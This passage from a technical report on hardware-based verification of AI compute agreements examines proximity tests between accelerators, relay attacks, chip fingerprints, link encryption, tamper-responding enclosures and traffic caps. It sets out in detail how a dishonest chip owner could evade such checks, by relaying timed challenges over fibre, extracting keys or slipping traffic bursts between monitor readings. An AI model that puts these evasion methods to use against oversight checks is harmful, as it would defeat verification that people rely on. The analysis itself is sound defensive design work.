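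Faster timing would not reveal the forwarding, because training can tolerate longer delays than a proximity test allows. A round trip through 40 km of fibre takes 0.4 milliseconds, or 0.004% of a ten-second training step. Bandwidth matters much more. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, a copy of the model sends about 1.3 terabytes per step, which would take 26 seconds through one data-centre port at 50 gigabytes per second and four months through a connection limited to 1 megabit per second. A proximity test therefore reveals little about the size of a cluster unless something also limits the traffic through every other port.

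### Owners who hide and owners who don't

Some owners are covert adversaries, who can cheat only as long as nobody notices, because discovery would bring sanctions or cause the other side to leave the agreement. Others are overt adversaries, who are willing to break the agreement openly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) matches the enclosure around an accelerator to the type of adversary. An enclosure that shows evidence of tampering is enough to discourage a covert adversary. An overt adversary does not care about evidence, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can extract its keys or bypass its rules.

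An owner who wants to hide the fraud needs emulators that pass each test and opened chips that still look intact when inspectors ask to see them. Suppose the owner has opened 36 of 720 accelerators and left traces that a laboratory would detect. If inspectors pick 57 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 36. Failed extractions are also risky, because the owner has to account for every chip it destroys. But a single failed proximity test would probably not expose the fraud, since the owner could blame a faulty cable.

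An owner willing to cheat openly can send the inspectors home, stop answering the remote verifier and connect all 720 accelerators into one cluster. The missing test results would reveal the breach at once but would not stop the training run. Stopping it would require chips that block fast connections unless they have recently passed a test, and the owner would then have to break into the chips to continue.

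The owner can recable the chips without opening them, so inspectors would find no damaged seals and nothing would trigger an enclosure to disable the accelerator.

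## What have proximity tests on real computers shown?

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs reports of the software the computer has loaded. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) pointed out that a user who receives such a report can't tell which TPM signed it. Malware on the user's computer can forward the request for a report to a TPM in the attacker's machine, which returns a genuine report of harmless software. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, and it is an early form of the relayed attestation described at the start.

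### Security chips that answer slowly

Parno considered distance bounding as a defence and rejected it. TPMs of the time took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times. Signing times also varied considerably between brands and on a single chip. A 1% variation in half a second would hide the delay from 500 km of cable. He also noted that a time limit is useless if the attacker extracts the key from a TPM and gives it to the malware, which can then answer locally. He discussed alternatives, including a dedicated socket that leads straight to the TPM and a barcode on the computer's case that identifies the chip.

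*Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) describes a protocol that uses timing to detect relays. A smart card requests a long series of signed reports from a TPM and compares the total time with measurements from a clean machine. A series of 200 exchanges took about 149 seconds, or 0.74 seconds each. The totals fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, probably because of how the operating system scheduled its work. Within the largest cluster, they varied so little that an extra 0.82 milliseconds would have stood out. Fink and colleagues calculated that a relay would need a 14.8-gigabit connection to add less delay than that, and concluded that the attacker would have to use a cable visible to anyone inspecting the machine.

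Fink and colleagues' calculation includes the time to transmit the data but not the time the signal spends in the cable. Over 200 exchanges, 0.82 milliseconds is 4.1 microseconds per exchange, enough for about 400 m of cable. A limit that also admitted the next cluster would allow more than 2 km. A limit that excluded that cluster would often fail honest machines, and they acknowledged that false alarms were likely. They timed the TPM and the smart card separately and never tested the complete system.

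Newer TPMs are faster, but still not fast enough for a proximity test. Ozga, Faqeh and colleagues (2022), in *SYNERGÍA*, measured 521 milliseconds for a report with a conventional RSA signature, 155 with a more compact type of signature and 107 with a keyed hash. The standard deviations were 2 to 4 milliseconds, equivalent to 200 to 400 km of cable. They therefore identify the local TPM by a random secret that the computer shares with it during startup.

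Ozga and colleagues use timing to check that a server is in the right data centre. The server measures how quickly it gets an answer from a trusted computer in the building, called a beacon. They argue that only machines in the same data centre can achieve the shortest times. But their example policy allows 2 milliseconds, which is long enough for a signal to travel through 200 km of fibre and back. An owner with a direct fibre connection could probably pass the check with a server in another city.

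### A USB device that times a protected program

Timing works much better if the responder can run a simple program instead of producing a signature. *ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) used this approach for Intel's SGX, which lets a processor run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the operating system cannot read. *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments* (Puddu, 2023) describes the design and experiments in full.

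The attacker in this work has taken over a server's software but cannot touch the server itself. The attacker could redirect the attestation to a machine at home, receive the secrets meant for the server's enclave, and then attack that machine's hardware at leisure. To prevent this, someone plugs a small trusted device into the server's USB 3.0 port.

1. The device checks the enclave's attestation, learns its public key and opens an encrypted connection to it.
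2. In each timed round, the device sends a random number. The enclave decrypts it, adds one and returns the encrypted result.
3. After 50 rounds, the device accepts the enclave if all the results are correct and at least 15 arrived within 186 microseconds.

The encryption takes place during the timed phase, which distance-bounding protocols normally avoid. This matters little here because the enclave needs only 6 to 10 microseconds to prepare its answer, and most of the delay comes from the USB connection and the software at both ends.

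The experimenters timed 20 million rounds. Honest exchanges averaged 185 microseconds, and 95% took between 150 and 200. Exchanges with a simulated relay averaged 264 microseconds, and 95% took between 209 and 650.

The simulated attacker had several advantages over a real one. Its computer was connected to the server by one metre of Ethernet cable. It needed no time to calculate, because the experimenters fixed the random numbers beforehand and gave it the answers. They also kept the network queues full, which had cut the round trip in a simple network test from 380 to 153 microseconds. They halved every network delay they measured to represent an attacker with an infinitely fast network card, but left the server's card unchanged because the attacker could not replace it.

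Puddu calculates that an honest enclave passes with a probability of 0.999999977 and the relay with a probability of 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴. These figures imply that about two in three honest rounds met the 186-microsecond limit, compared with about one in 1,100 relayed rounds. The relay's chance of passing is so small because it must meet the limit in at least 15 of 50 rounds. The calculation assumes that rounds are independent, and 20 million rounds are far too few to check such a small probability directly. It also applies only to the simulated relay. A faster relay would be more likely to meet the limit in each round, and its chance of passing would rise very steeply.

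After the first test, the device keeps sending challenges, 83 per second in one example. It pauses the connection if a reply takes 205 microseconds or more, and ends it if two recent replies are that slow. Puddu puts the chance of wrongly ending an honest connection at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ over ten years. This seems far too low, because the figure is the square of the chance that one honest reply is that slow (about 1 in 79) and so covers only a single pair of replies. At 83 replies per second, two slow replies in a row would occur about every 75 seconds if the delays were independent.

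The penalty for a missed deadline therefore needs to be mild. In the simulations for *5G CATS*, an honest chip misses about one round in a thousand. Each pass allows the chip to compute for a limited period, so a chip that misses a round loses at most one period, while a relay keeps missing rounds until the system flags it.

### Machines in the same rack

Puddu's results show that the USB device can detect a relay to another server in the same rack if the servers communicate over Ethernet. However, some data centres use InfiniBand, a faster network with delays as low as 7 microseconds. Honest replies over USB vary by 10 to 20 microseconds, which is enough to hide such a relay. Puddu concedes that the prototype cannot catch every relay between neighbouring machines, and suggests a timing device on the PCIe bus, where delays can be as low as 1 microsecond.

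The server's owner could do without InfiniBand by moving the server to another hall and connecting the USB device to it through an optical extension. Puddu excludes custom wiring because the attacker in that work has no physical access, but an owner has it. A hundred metres of fibre would add 1 microsecond to each round trip, much less than the normal variation, so the server would almost certainly still pass.

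The table shows how far these systems fall short of the requirements for a test between accelerators. The last column gives the greatest distance from which a signal travelling at the speed of light could return in the time shown.

| Responder | Time to answer | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|
| TPM with an RSA signature | 521 milliseconds | 78,000 km |
| TPM with a keyed hash | 107 milliseconds | 16,000 km |
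| Enclave over USB 3.0 | 185 microseconds | 28 km |
| GPU over NVLink | 2.2 microseconds | 330 m |
| Responder in the eight-round example | 5 nanoseconds | 75 cm |

The enclave takes 37,000 times as long as the responder in the eight-round example. Dhar and colleagues could detect relays because ordinary network equipment added about 79 microseconds, several times more than the variation in honest replies. An analogue relay between accelerators might add only 2 nanoseconds plus the signal's travel time. The remote verifier could detect it in the same way only if honest replies varied by less than the delay it adds.

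Dhar and colleagues designed a separate scheme to stop an attacker who has extracted an attestation key from another processor. Such an attacker can emulate an enclave on the server, where it passes any timing test. To prevent this, the person in charge of the server restarts it from the USB device, which loads a minimal version of Linux without network functions. This system then starts a special enclave. When the person presses a button on the device, the device sends the enclave a random key. The enclave encrypts the key so that only the same enclave on the same processor can recover it, and returns the encrypted copy for the device to store.

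The server then restarts with its normal software. Each time the device checks an enclave, it sends back the encrypted copy of the key. The special enclave decrypts the copy, uses the key to prove its identity, and confirms which other enclaves are running on the same processor. An emulator with a key from a different processor cannot decrypt the copy.

The scheme assumes that the server's built-in startup software is trustworthy and that the person pressing the button is honest. A dishonest owner could have an emulator running when the device provides its key. For accelerators, someone other than the owner, perhaps the manufacturer or an inspector, would therefore need to carry out this first step.

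### What delays reveal about layout

Researchers have also measured delays inside AI hardware to understand its performance, in tests that involved no attacker. In 2019, Jia and colleagues timed small transfers between 16 Graphcore processors mounted in pairs on eight boards.

| Route | Delay when idle (nanoseconds) | Delay under load (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Within one processor | 133 | 165 |
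| To the other processor on the same board | 633 | 2,521 |
| To another board, with a direct link | 524 | 2,524 |
| To another board, without a direct link | 779 | 5,989 |

The delay to a processor on a neighbouring board was 109 nanoseconds shorter than the delay to the one on the same board, so converting these delays into distances would put the processors in the wrong order. The delays did reveal the wiring. Each processor had the shortest delay to its counterparts on the neighbouring boards, and the processors on the two end boards had only one such counterpart.

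A remote verifier that trusted the chips could use a map like this to detect that the owner had removed a direct link, because the indirect route took 255 nanoseconds longer. It would have to stop other traffic first, because heavy traffic made transfers between processors 4 to 7.7 times slower. It would also have to use the same timing method every time, because different methods gave different delays. Within a single processor, the chip's own profiling tool gave 37 to 98 nanoseconds, while the method used for the table gave 133 on average because it included a synchronisation step.

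Alpay and Alpay's more recent measurements show that a difference of about 30 clock cycles in memory delay does not reveal whether two circuits are on separate pieces of silicon. On the B200, a memory read took 278 cycles on average within one piece of silicon and 308 if it crossed to the other, which is the 15.5-nanosecond difference mentioned earlier. But they found almost the same difference, 31 cycles, on an H200, which is a single piece of silicon with a cache in two halves. An older V100, whose cache is not divided, showed no such gap. The pattern does help to identify the type of GPU.

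### Can a fingerprint stop a relay?

Chips of the same design differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect, and software can turn those differences into a fingerprint. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes hardware fingerprints as far more robust against relays and cloning than fingerprints based on software. This is plausible for cloning, since an owner who copies a chip's key does not copy its physical differences. It is less plausible for relays, because the genuine chip can produce the fingerprint itself.

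*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) fingerprints GPUs by small rounding differences in their calculations, which distinguish one GPU model from another but not two GPUs of the same model. This is enough for the paper's purpose of checking what kind of GPU did the work, but it would not help a remote verifier identify one chip in a hall full of identical accelerators.

Alpay and Alpay instead map how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to read different parts of memory. The map barely changed during the six-hour RTX 5090 run mentioned earlier. Their software then correctly identified which of two GPUs each processing unit belonged to, but the second GPU was a different product, an RTX PRO 6000 with 188 processing units instead of 170. They acknowledge that this does not test whether the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model, and they rely on earlier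 research for that.

They also store two hashes in one certificate, one of the network timings and one of the latency map, which takes about 2.5 seconds to produce. The hashes would reveal later changes to either record, but they do not rule out the relay described at the start, in which a nearby machine answers the network packets and the real GPU supplies the map. As they describe it, the certificate also contains no fresh challenge, so an owner might be able to submit a map recorded before the GPU moved.

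Tee and Happel's method does include a challenge, which is a random seed. Many threads on the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed depends on small differences in the hardware. The seed selects the threads and adds delays, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the chips are sold, the manufacturer or another trusted party records their fingerprints for many seeds. A remote verifier can later send a chip one of these seeds and compare the result with the recorded fingerprint.

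Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. They used eight of the ten runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The 95% confidence interval for the second result extends down to 98.5% because there were so few GPUs.

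The software always picked the closest match among the 24 known chips, so these accuracy figures do not show how often it would accept an unregistered chip or a simulated fingerprint. Tee and Happel say the fingerprints still need testing at different temperatures, after transport and over a chip's lifetime.

Registration looks practical. If every test uses a new seed, weekly tests for five years need 260 seeds. Running each seed eight times, at 2.9 seconds per run, would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes per chip.

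The length of a run is a much bigger problem for measuring distance. Tee and Happel warn that an owner could use any variation in the running time, or any way to shorten it, to move the chip. Overclocking the GPU to run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for 2,900 km of cable. To limit the slack to 2 nanoseconds, the remote verifier would have to predict the running time to within one part in a billion.

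They also require that nobody can produce the fingerprint in time without live access to the chip. This rules out simulation but not relaying, because an owner who relays the challenge has live access. A small box in the rack can forward the seed to the genuine accelerator 40 km away and return the result, just as it could forward a signature. The detour adds 0.4 milliseconds, or 0.014% of the running time.

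Adding the fingerprint to a nanosecond test would not make the relay any harder for the remote verifier to be fooled by. If the accelerator's key is still safe, the timed phase exposes the box without the fingerprint, because the genuine answers arrive too late. If the owner has extracted the key, the box can answer the timed challenges itself and get the fingerprint from the distant accelerator. Both results are then correct, even though they come from devices 40 km apart.

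Deriving the timed answers from the fingerprint would not solve this either. The accelerator would have to finish the race before the timed phase began, which would give the owner time to send the fingerprint to the box. A fingerprint could stop a relay only if the chip's physical irregularities determined each timed answer within nanoseconds of the challenge and the owner could not predict the answers. Both of the two GPU methods are far slower than that.

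Even a slow fingerprint constrains an owner who has extracted the keys, because every accelerator has to stay in working order, connected to its box and ready to interrupt its work for about three seconds whenever a test arrives. If the test checked only the keys, the owner could sell or destroy the genuine accelerators and use the boxes to respond in their place indefinitely.

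## Which safeguards cover what timing cannot?

The rerouted lanes described above are useless to the owner if the two tested chips encrypt everything they send each other with a key that never leaves their sealed parts.

### Encrypting the links

Petrie and Aarne describe how a whole group of FlexHEG accelerators could set up such encryption. They call each accelerator's secure processor its guarantee processor. The group forms in seven steps.

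1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from this declaration where it will send data.
3. It looks up the recipients' public keys in a local table, or requests them from an outside authority that has to approve the list and can limit time or bandwidth.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
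5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they may communicate with the sender.
7. They load the key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

A chip that is not on the list never receives a key, so a hidden cable to it is useless. Each sender uses one key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. But an owner who breaks into one member of the group can read what the others send it and forge messages in their names. A switch that adds up gradients in transit must also join the group because it has to decrypt them first.

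The scheme relies on the seal on every member chip staying intact. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters, acting as a bridge. To fake the presence of missing chips, an owner needs a separate key for each one, but opening one chip in each of two pods might be enough to connect them. Four such bridges, each with a 50-gigabyte-per-second port, could carry DeepSeek-R1's gradients in less than 7 seconds per training step.

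Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption for an H100. Its NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second, and AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects changes to the data, takes about 75 operations per byte. The chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so the share is

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4%,

which they round to 3% of the chip's computing power. They present this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and dedicated circuits might do better.

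The measured slowdown is larger. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 machine with and without its protected mode. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers between GPUs by 11 to 18%, and training on eight GPUs ran 10 to 13% slower. For one common group operation, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 10%, but the speeds they list, 185 and 156 gigabytes per second, give 16%. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

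A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. The extra 10.8 microseconds correspond to 1.6 km, so a proximity test should not send its timed bits through this path. The protected mode also restricts the GPU's finer timers, because programs could use them to spy on protected data. A dedicated responder beside the link pins avoids both problems. It could also encrypt the timed bits, since with AES-GCM it can prepare the random-looking stream in advance and then only has to combine it with the data by exclusive-or, which takes a single logic gate.

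For devices that cannot encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne propose authenticating a random sample of the data. The sender attaches a code to every block, but most of the codes are fake, and only the two chips know which are real. The receiver checks some of the real ones. Suppose one block in 100 has a real code and the receiver checks half of those. An owner who alters 1,000 blocks then escapes detection with probability (1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 150. One exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would fill about five billion blocks of 256 bytes, so a hidden chip could not realistically send its results into the group by altering blocks. It could still read everything on the cable, because the sampled checks don't hide the data.

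### What current accelerators encrypt

Nvidia's H100 and H200 can encrypt their connection to the host processor, but in the protected mode for eight-GPU systems, Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on the company's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose NVLink traffic. It adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain, but this would be a weak obstacle for a state.

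The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption circuits in the links. Nvidia supports encrypted NVLink among up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 systems. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this to all 72 GPUs in a rack. Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production. Other manufacturers may be further behind. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's accelerators do not yet support this kind of protection.

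These products protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machines. They don't stop an owner who is also the customer from turning encryption off or adding more GPUs. To enforce a cluster limit, the firmware would have to refuse unencrypted links and accept keys only for an approved group. The newest chips already have the necessary circuits, so much of the remaining work would be in firmware that only the manufacturer can sign.

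### Tying the data key to the timed exchange

A relay can still forward the encrypted bits unchanged. If someone moves the responding chip, B, to a hall 1 km away and uses two relay boxes to carry its traffic over fibre, B decrypts the data as before, 5 microseconds later. Petrie and Aarne's session keys are random numbers, so holding one shows that B belongs to the group but not that it is nearby.

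The two chips can instead derive a data key from the timed exchange. After a test with Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, each chip calculates

data key = H(K, both nonces, all challenges, all answers),

where H is a keyed hash and K is the secret key they already share. The timing chip, A, uses the result only if every answer was correct and arrived on time. The challenges and answers cross the cable in the open, so they add no secrecy. They ensure that both chips get the same key only if they saw the same exchange.

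This has the same effect on a relay as Brands and Chaum's final signature. A single wrong guess leaves the two chips with different keys, so the link does not work. This lowers the relay's chance of success from 3/4 to 1/2 per round, so 20 rounds are enough instead of 49.

In a larger group, A could add this key to step 5 and use it as a second layer of encryption around its session key. A distant member would then never receive a usable session key. Testing every pair among 72 accelerators would take 2,556 exchanges. With half a microsecond of timed bits per exchange, the timed bits would take a little over a millisecond in total. Where the cables lead to a switch, each accelerator would test its distance to the switch instead.

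With this design, an owner who stops answering the remote verifier still can't use a fast link without a timed exchange. But B keeps its key after the test, so a single test is not enough.

### How often should the chips repeat the test?

The chips can discard the data key whenever the link loses its signal and require a new proximity test before they resume. Unplugging a cable or moving a tray would then end the session. Ordinary faults would also end it, but repeating the test takes only microseconds. An owner might still insert equipment that maintains the signal while the link is being altered, so the chips should also repeat the test while the link is running.

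If the owner knows the test schedule, the longest safe interval between tests is twice the time needed to recable. If moving a tray takes ten minutes each way, tests every 20 minutes leave no time to use it elsewhere, while hourly tests leave 40 minutes.

Tests can be much less frequent if the owner cannot predict them. The chip can run a test at random each minute, with the same probability every time, so the timing of the last test doesn't help predict the next. If the average interval between tests is *M*, an owner who takes a chip away for a time *A* avoids every test with probability e^(−*A*/*M*).

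| Time away, including both moves | Chance of escape, tests every 20 minutes on average | Tests every hour on average | Tests every day on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22% | 61% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 0.01% | 5% | 88% |
| 1 day | Negligible | Negligible | 37% |
| 1 week | Negligible | Negligible | 0.1% |

For a 95% chance of detecting a chip's absence, the average interval between random tests should be a third of the time the chip is away. A large training run takes weeks, so an average of one test a day would be enough to catch an owner who removed the chips for the whole run. Scheduling exactly one test a day at a random hour would be worse, because after a test at nine in the morning, the owner would know that the chip would not be tested again before midnight.

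An electronic switch in the cable is much faster than a person with a trolley. Suppose it takes 5 milliseconds to redirect the link and resynchronise the chips, and another 5 milliseconds to change back. Tests would then have to run every 10 milliseconds. If each test interrupted traffic for 5 microseconds, testing would use 0.05% of the link's capacity. That is acceptable, but deriving the data key from the timed exchange is a better defence because the chips on the other side of the switch would not have the key.

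Many failed tests will have innocent causes. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, 720 accelerators would have an interruption about every two and a half days, and the remote verifier could hardly treat each one as a violation. A more workable rule would be to keep the link slow until the chip passes again, and send an inspector if it still does not respond.

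### Sealed enclosures and inspection

All of these methods need keys that the owner cannot read. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector afterwards that someone has opened it. It probably needs no battery, so manufacturers could build it sooner than a tamper-responding one. A tamper-responding enclosure detects an intrusion, for example by measuring the electrical resistance of a conducting mesh in its walls, and then erases the keys or destroys the chip. It needs a battery to detect intrusions when the power is off.

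For a proximity test, erasing the keys is enough to prevent emulation. The owner's box would have no key to answer with, and the remote verifier would notice the missing answers. If the enclosure were only tamper-evident, the owner could extract a key and use it until the next inspection. Destroying the chip is necessary only against the overt adversaries described earlier.

Petrie and Aarne also describe enclosures that generate a key from the mesh's electrical properties, so drilling through the mesh changes the key. These enclosures work without a battery, but reading the key may take seconds. Some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure would also need active sensors.

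Petrie and colleagues suggest adapting the tests of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Its highest rating, level 4, covers tamper-responding enclosures, and IBM and Private Machines sell products with this rating. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these devices, although researchers once extracted a key from an older IBM model. They think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. A level 4 certificate would be useful evidence of tamper resistance, but a remote verifier should not assume that a certified device can withstand a state.

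Heat is harder to manage in an enclosed AI chip than in a small cryptographic device. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that 700 watts flowing from a chip of 820 square millimetres through 2 cm of copper would make the inside 42 °C hotter than the outside, so the chip would reach 62 °C if the outside were at 20 °C. The difference is proportional to the thickness, so a 2 mm wall would add only about 4 °C, not counting the joints between the layers, which would add more. Another option is a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

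The choice between sealing one chip and sealing a tray depends partly on how often the enclosure must be opened for repairs. If every interruption in the Llama 3 run had required opening an enclosure, a single sealed accelerator would need opening about once in five years, a tray of four every 15 months and a rack of 72 every 26 days. Many faults only need a restart, so the real intervals would be longer. A larger enclosure could also contain spare chips, but an attacker who defeats it gets access to all the chips inside.

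A sealed tray keeps its accelerators together without any timing, as long as the seal holds, but it may not enclose their links. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, each tray holds four GPUs, and their NVLink cables run to switches in separate trays. Sealing the trays would leave these cables exposed, and the owner could redirect them. Only a seal around the whole rack would contain the links, but it would also make maintenance hardest.

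False alarms add to the cost of enclosures that respond to tampering. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once per 100 years of operation on average, an owner with 720 chips would lose about seven a year, and an owner with 100,000 would lose 1,000. Erasing the keys would be a milder response, but someone the remote verifier trusts would then have to install new ones. O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely replace broken chips in a fixed group as an open question.

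Inspectors can find things that no exchange between chips would reveal, such as an extra cable from a chip that never moved. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires physical security, with guards, access controls and inspections to confirm that the devices are wired correctly, rather than relying on seals or signing keys alone. Inspectors would not have to look inside the chips, but a rival state would have to let them into the building.

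### A clock that the owner does not control

A sealed timing chip still belongs to the owner, who supplies its power and possibly its clock signal. The remote verifier could instead install its own timing device, which would make most of the clock defences described earlier unnecessary and prevent the owner from signing invented times with a key stolen from an accelerator. The device would not reveal an emulated chip or a circuit that responds faster.

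The device has to use the same link as the training data. If it used a separate port, as the USB device for testing protected programs did, the owner could leave that port connected and reroute everything else. It should also be close to the accelerators, because the time limit has to allow for every metre of cable between them. A good place would be beside the switch that connects the accelerators in a rack, where one device could test all 72. Someone also has to fix it to the rack and guard it, or the owner could move it to the other hall along with the missing chips.

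A simpler device could only observe the exchange and measure the interval between each challenge and its answer. On an optical link, a passive splitter beside the timing chip could send it a copy of the light. This would expose a slow clock in the timing chip, but not a dishonest timing chip that had told the responding chip its challenges in advance, because answers prepared early would look like quick ones. To prevent this, the device has to choose and send the challenges itself, which requires a secret key shared with each responding chip.

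The owner will worry that a rival is using a device on its fastest links to spy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar concern with a gateway that records hashes of the data entering and leaving a data centre. The remote verifier receives only the hashes. A passive splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the owner a copy of what is sent, so the owner can check that the cable carries nothing else. The two sides don't need a processor that they both trust.

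A timing device could send its results the same way. It would also see only encrypted data if the accelerators encrypted their links. The gateway should stay out of the timed path because it changes packet timing to remove hidden signals. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They assume the building is physically monitored so that no traffic can bypass the gateway.

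### Capping traffic at the group's boundary

None of these measures stops the owner's software from taking decrypted data out of one port and sending it through another. A limit on all traffic leaving the group stops this, or at least makes it too slow to be useful.

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a prototype of this safeguard, which they tested on four A100 GPUs in the experiment described at the start. A monitoring program on each of the two servers reported network traffic every 15 seconds, and an alarm went off if traffic exceeded 1 megabyte per second or totaled more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly limit is stricter for steady traffic because it allows an average of only 0.56 megabytes per second. Generating text, images and video stayed below the per-second limit, although image generation reached about 0.7 megabytes per second. Loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded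 that limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

They also tried to evade the alarm with DiLoCo, the method with infrequent synchronisation mentioned earlier. Each server worked alone for 500 steps before the servers combined their results. Total traffic fell to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, and the monitor detected them.

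An enforced bandwidth limit would also have slowed this run. At 1 megabyte per second, its 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours to send, while ordinary training sent over 10 terabytes in roughly an hour and a half. But if DiLoCo could work with one-twentieth as many exchanges, the delay would almost disappear. The experiment tested only one interval between exchanges, on a small model, so it does not show how far an owner could reduce them.

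Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software version "trivially spoofable" because the owner controls the computers that measure and report the traffic. The monitor watched only the main network card and the PCIe bus, so it would have missed traffic on a second network. An owner could also time short bursts to fall between the 15-second readings, up to the hourly limit. A cap enforced by hardware outside the owner's control would avoid the false reports and the gaps between readings, but it would still have to cover every cable. It would not prevent training within the group.

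Whether a distance test adds anything depends on where the cap is.

| Location of the cap | What the owner can still try | Value of a distance test |
|---|---|---|
| Inside each sealed accelerator, on every port | Break the seals | Little, because the group cannot grow wherever its members are |
| In a guarded box at the boundary, with inspected cables | Move chips out from behind the box between inspections | High, because it shows which chips are still near the box |
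| In a guarded box, with cables that nobody inspects | Connect extra cables to chips that stay in place | Low, because those chips pass |
| In the owner's software | Falsify the reports | Low, because it does not show how much data the chips send |

In the first case, 72 accelerators spread over two halls still count as 72, so the distance between them is irrelevant under an agreement that limits cluster size. A distance test would be useful there only if the agreement also required the chips to stay at a declared site, for example so that inspectors could find and count them.

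In the second case, the guarded box could contain both the cap and the remote verifier's clock. If the owner removed 36 of the 72 accelerators behind it, each missing chip would answer late or not at all. The box would also be the natural place to check the approved list of keys. If the chips refused to send unencrypted data through any port, this check would make an extra cable much less useful.
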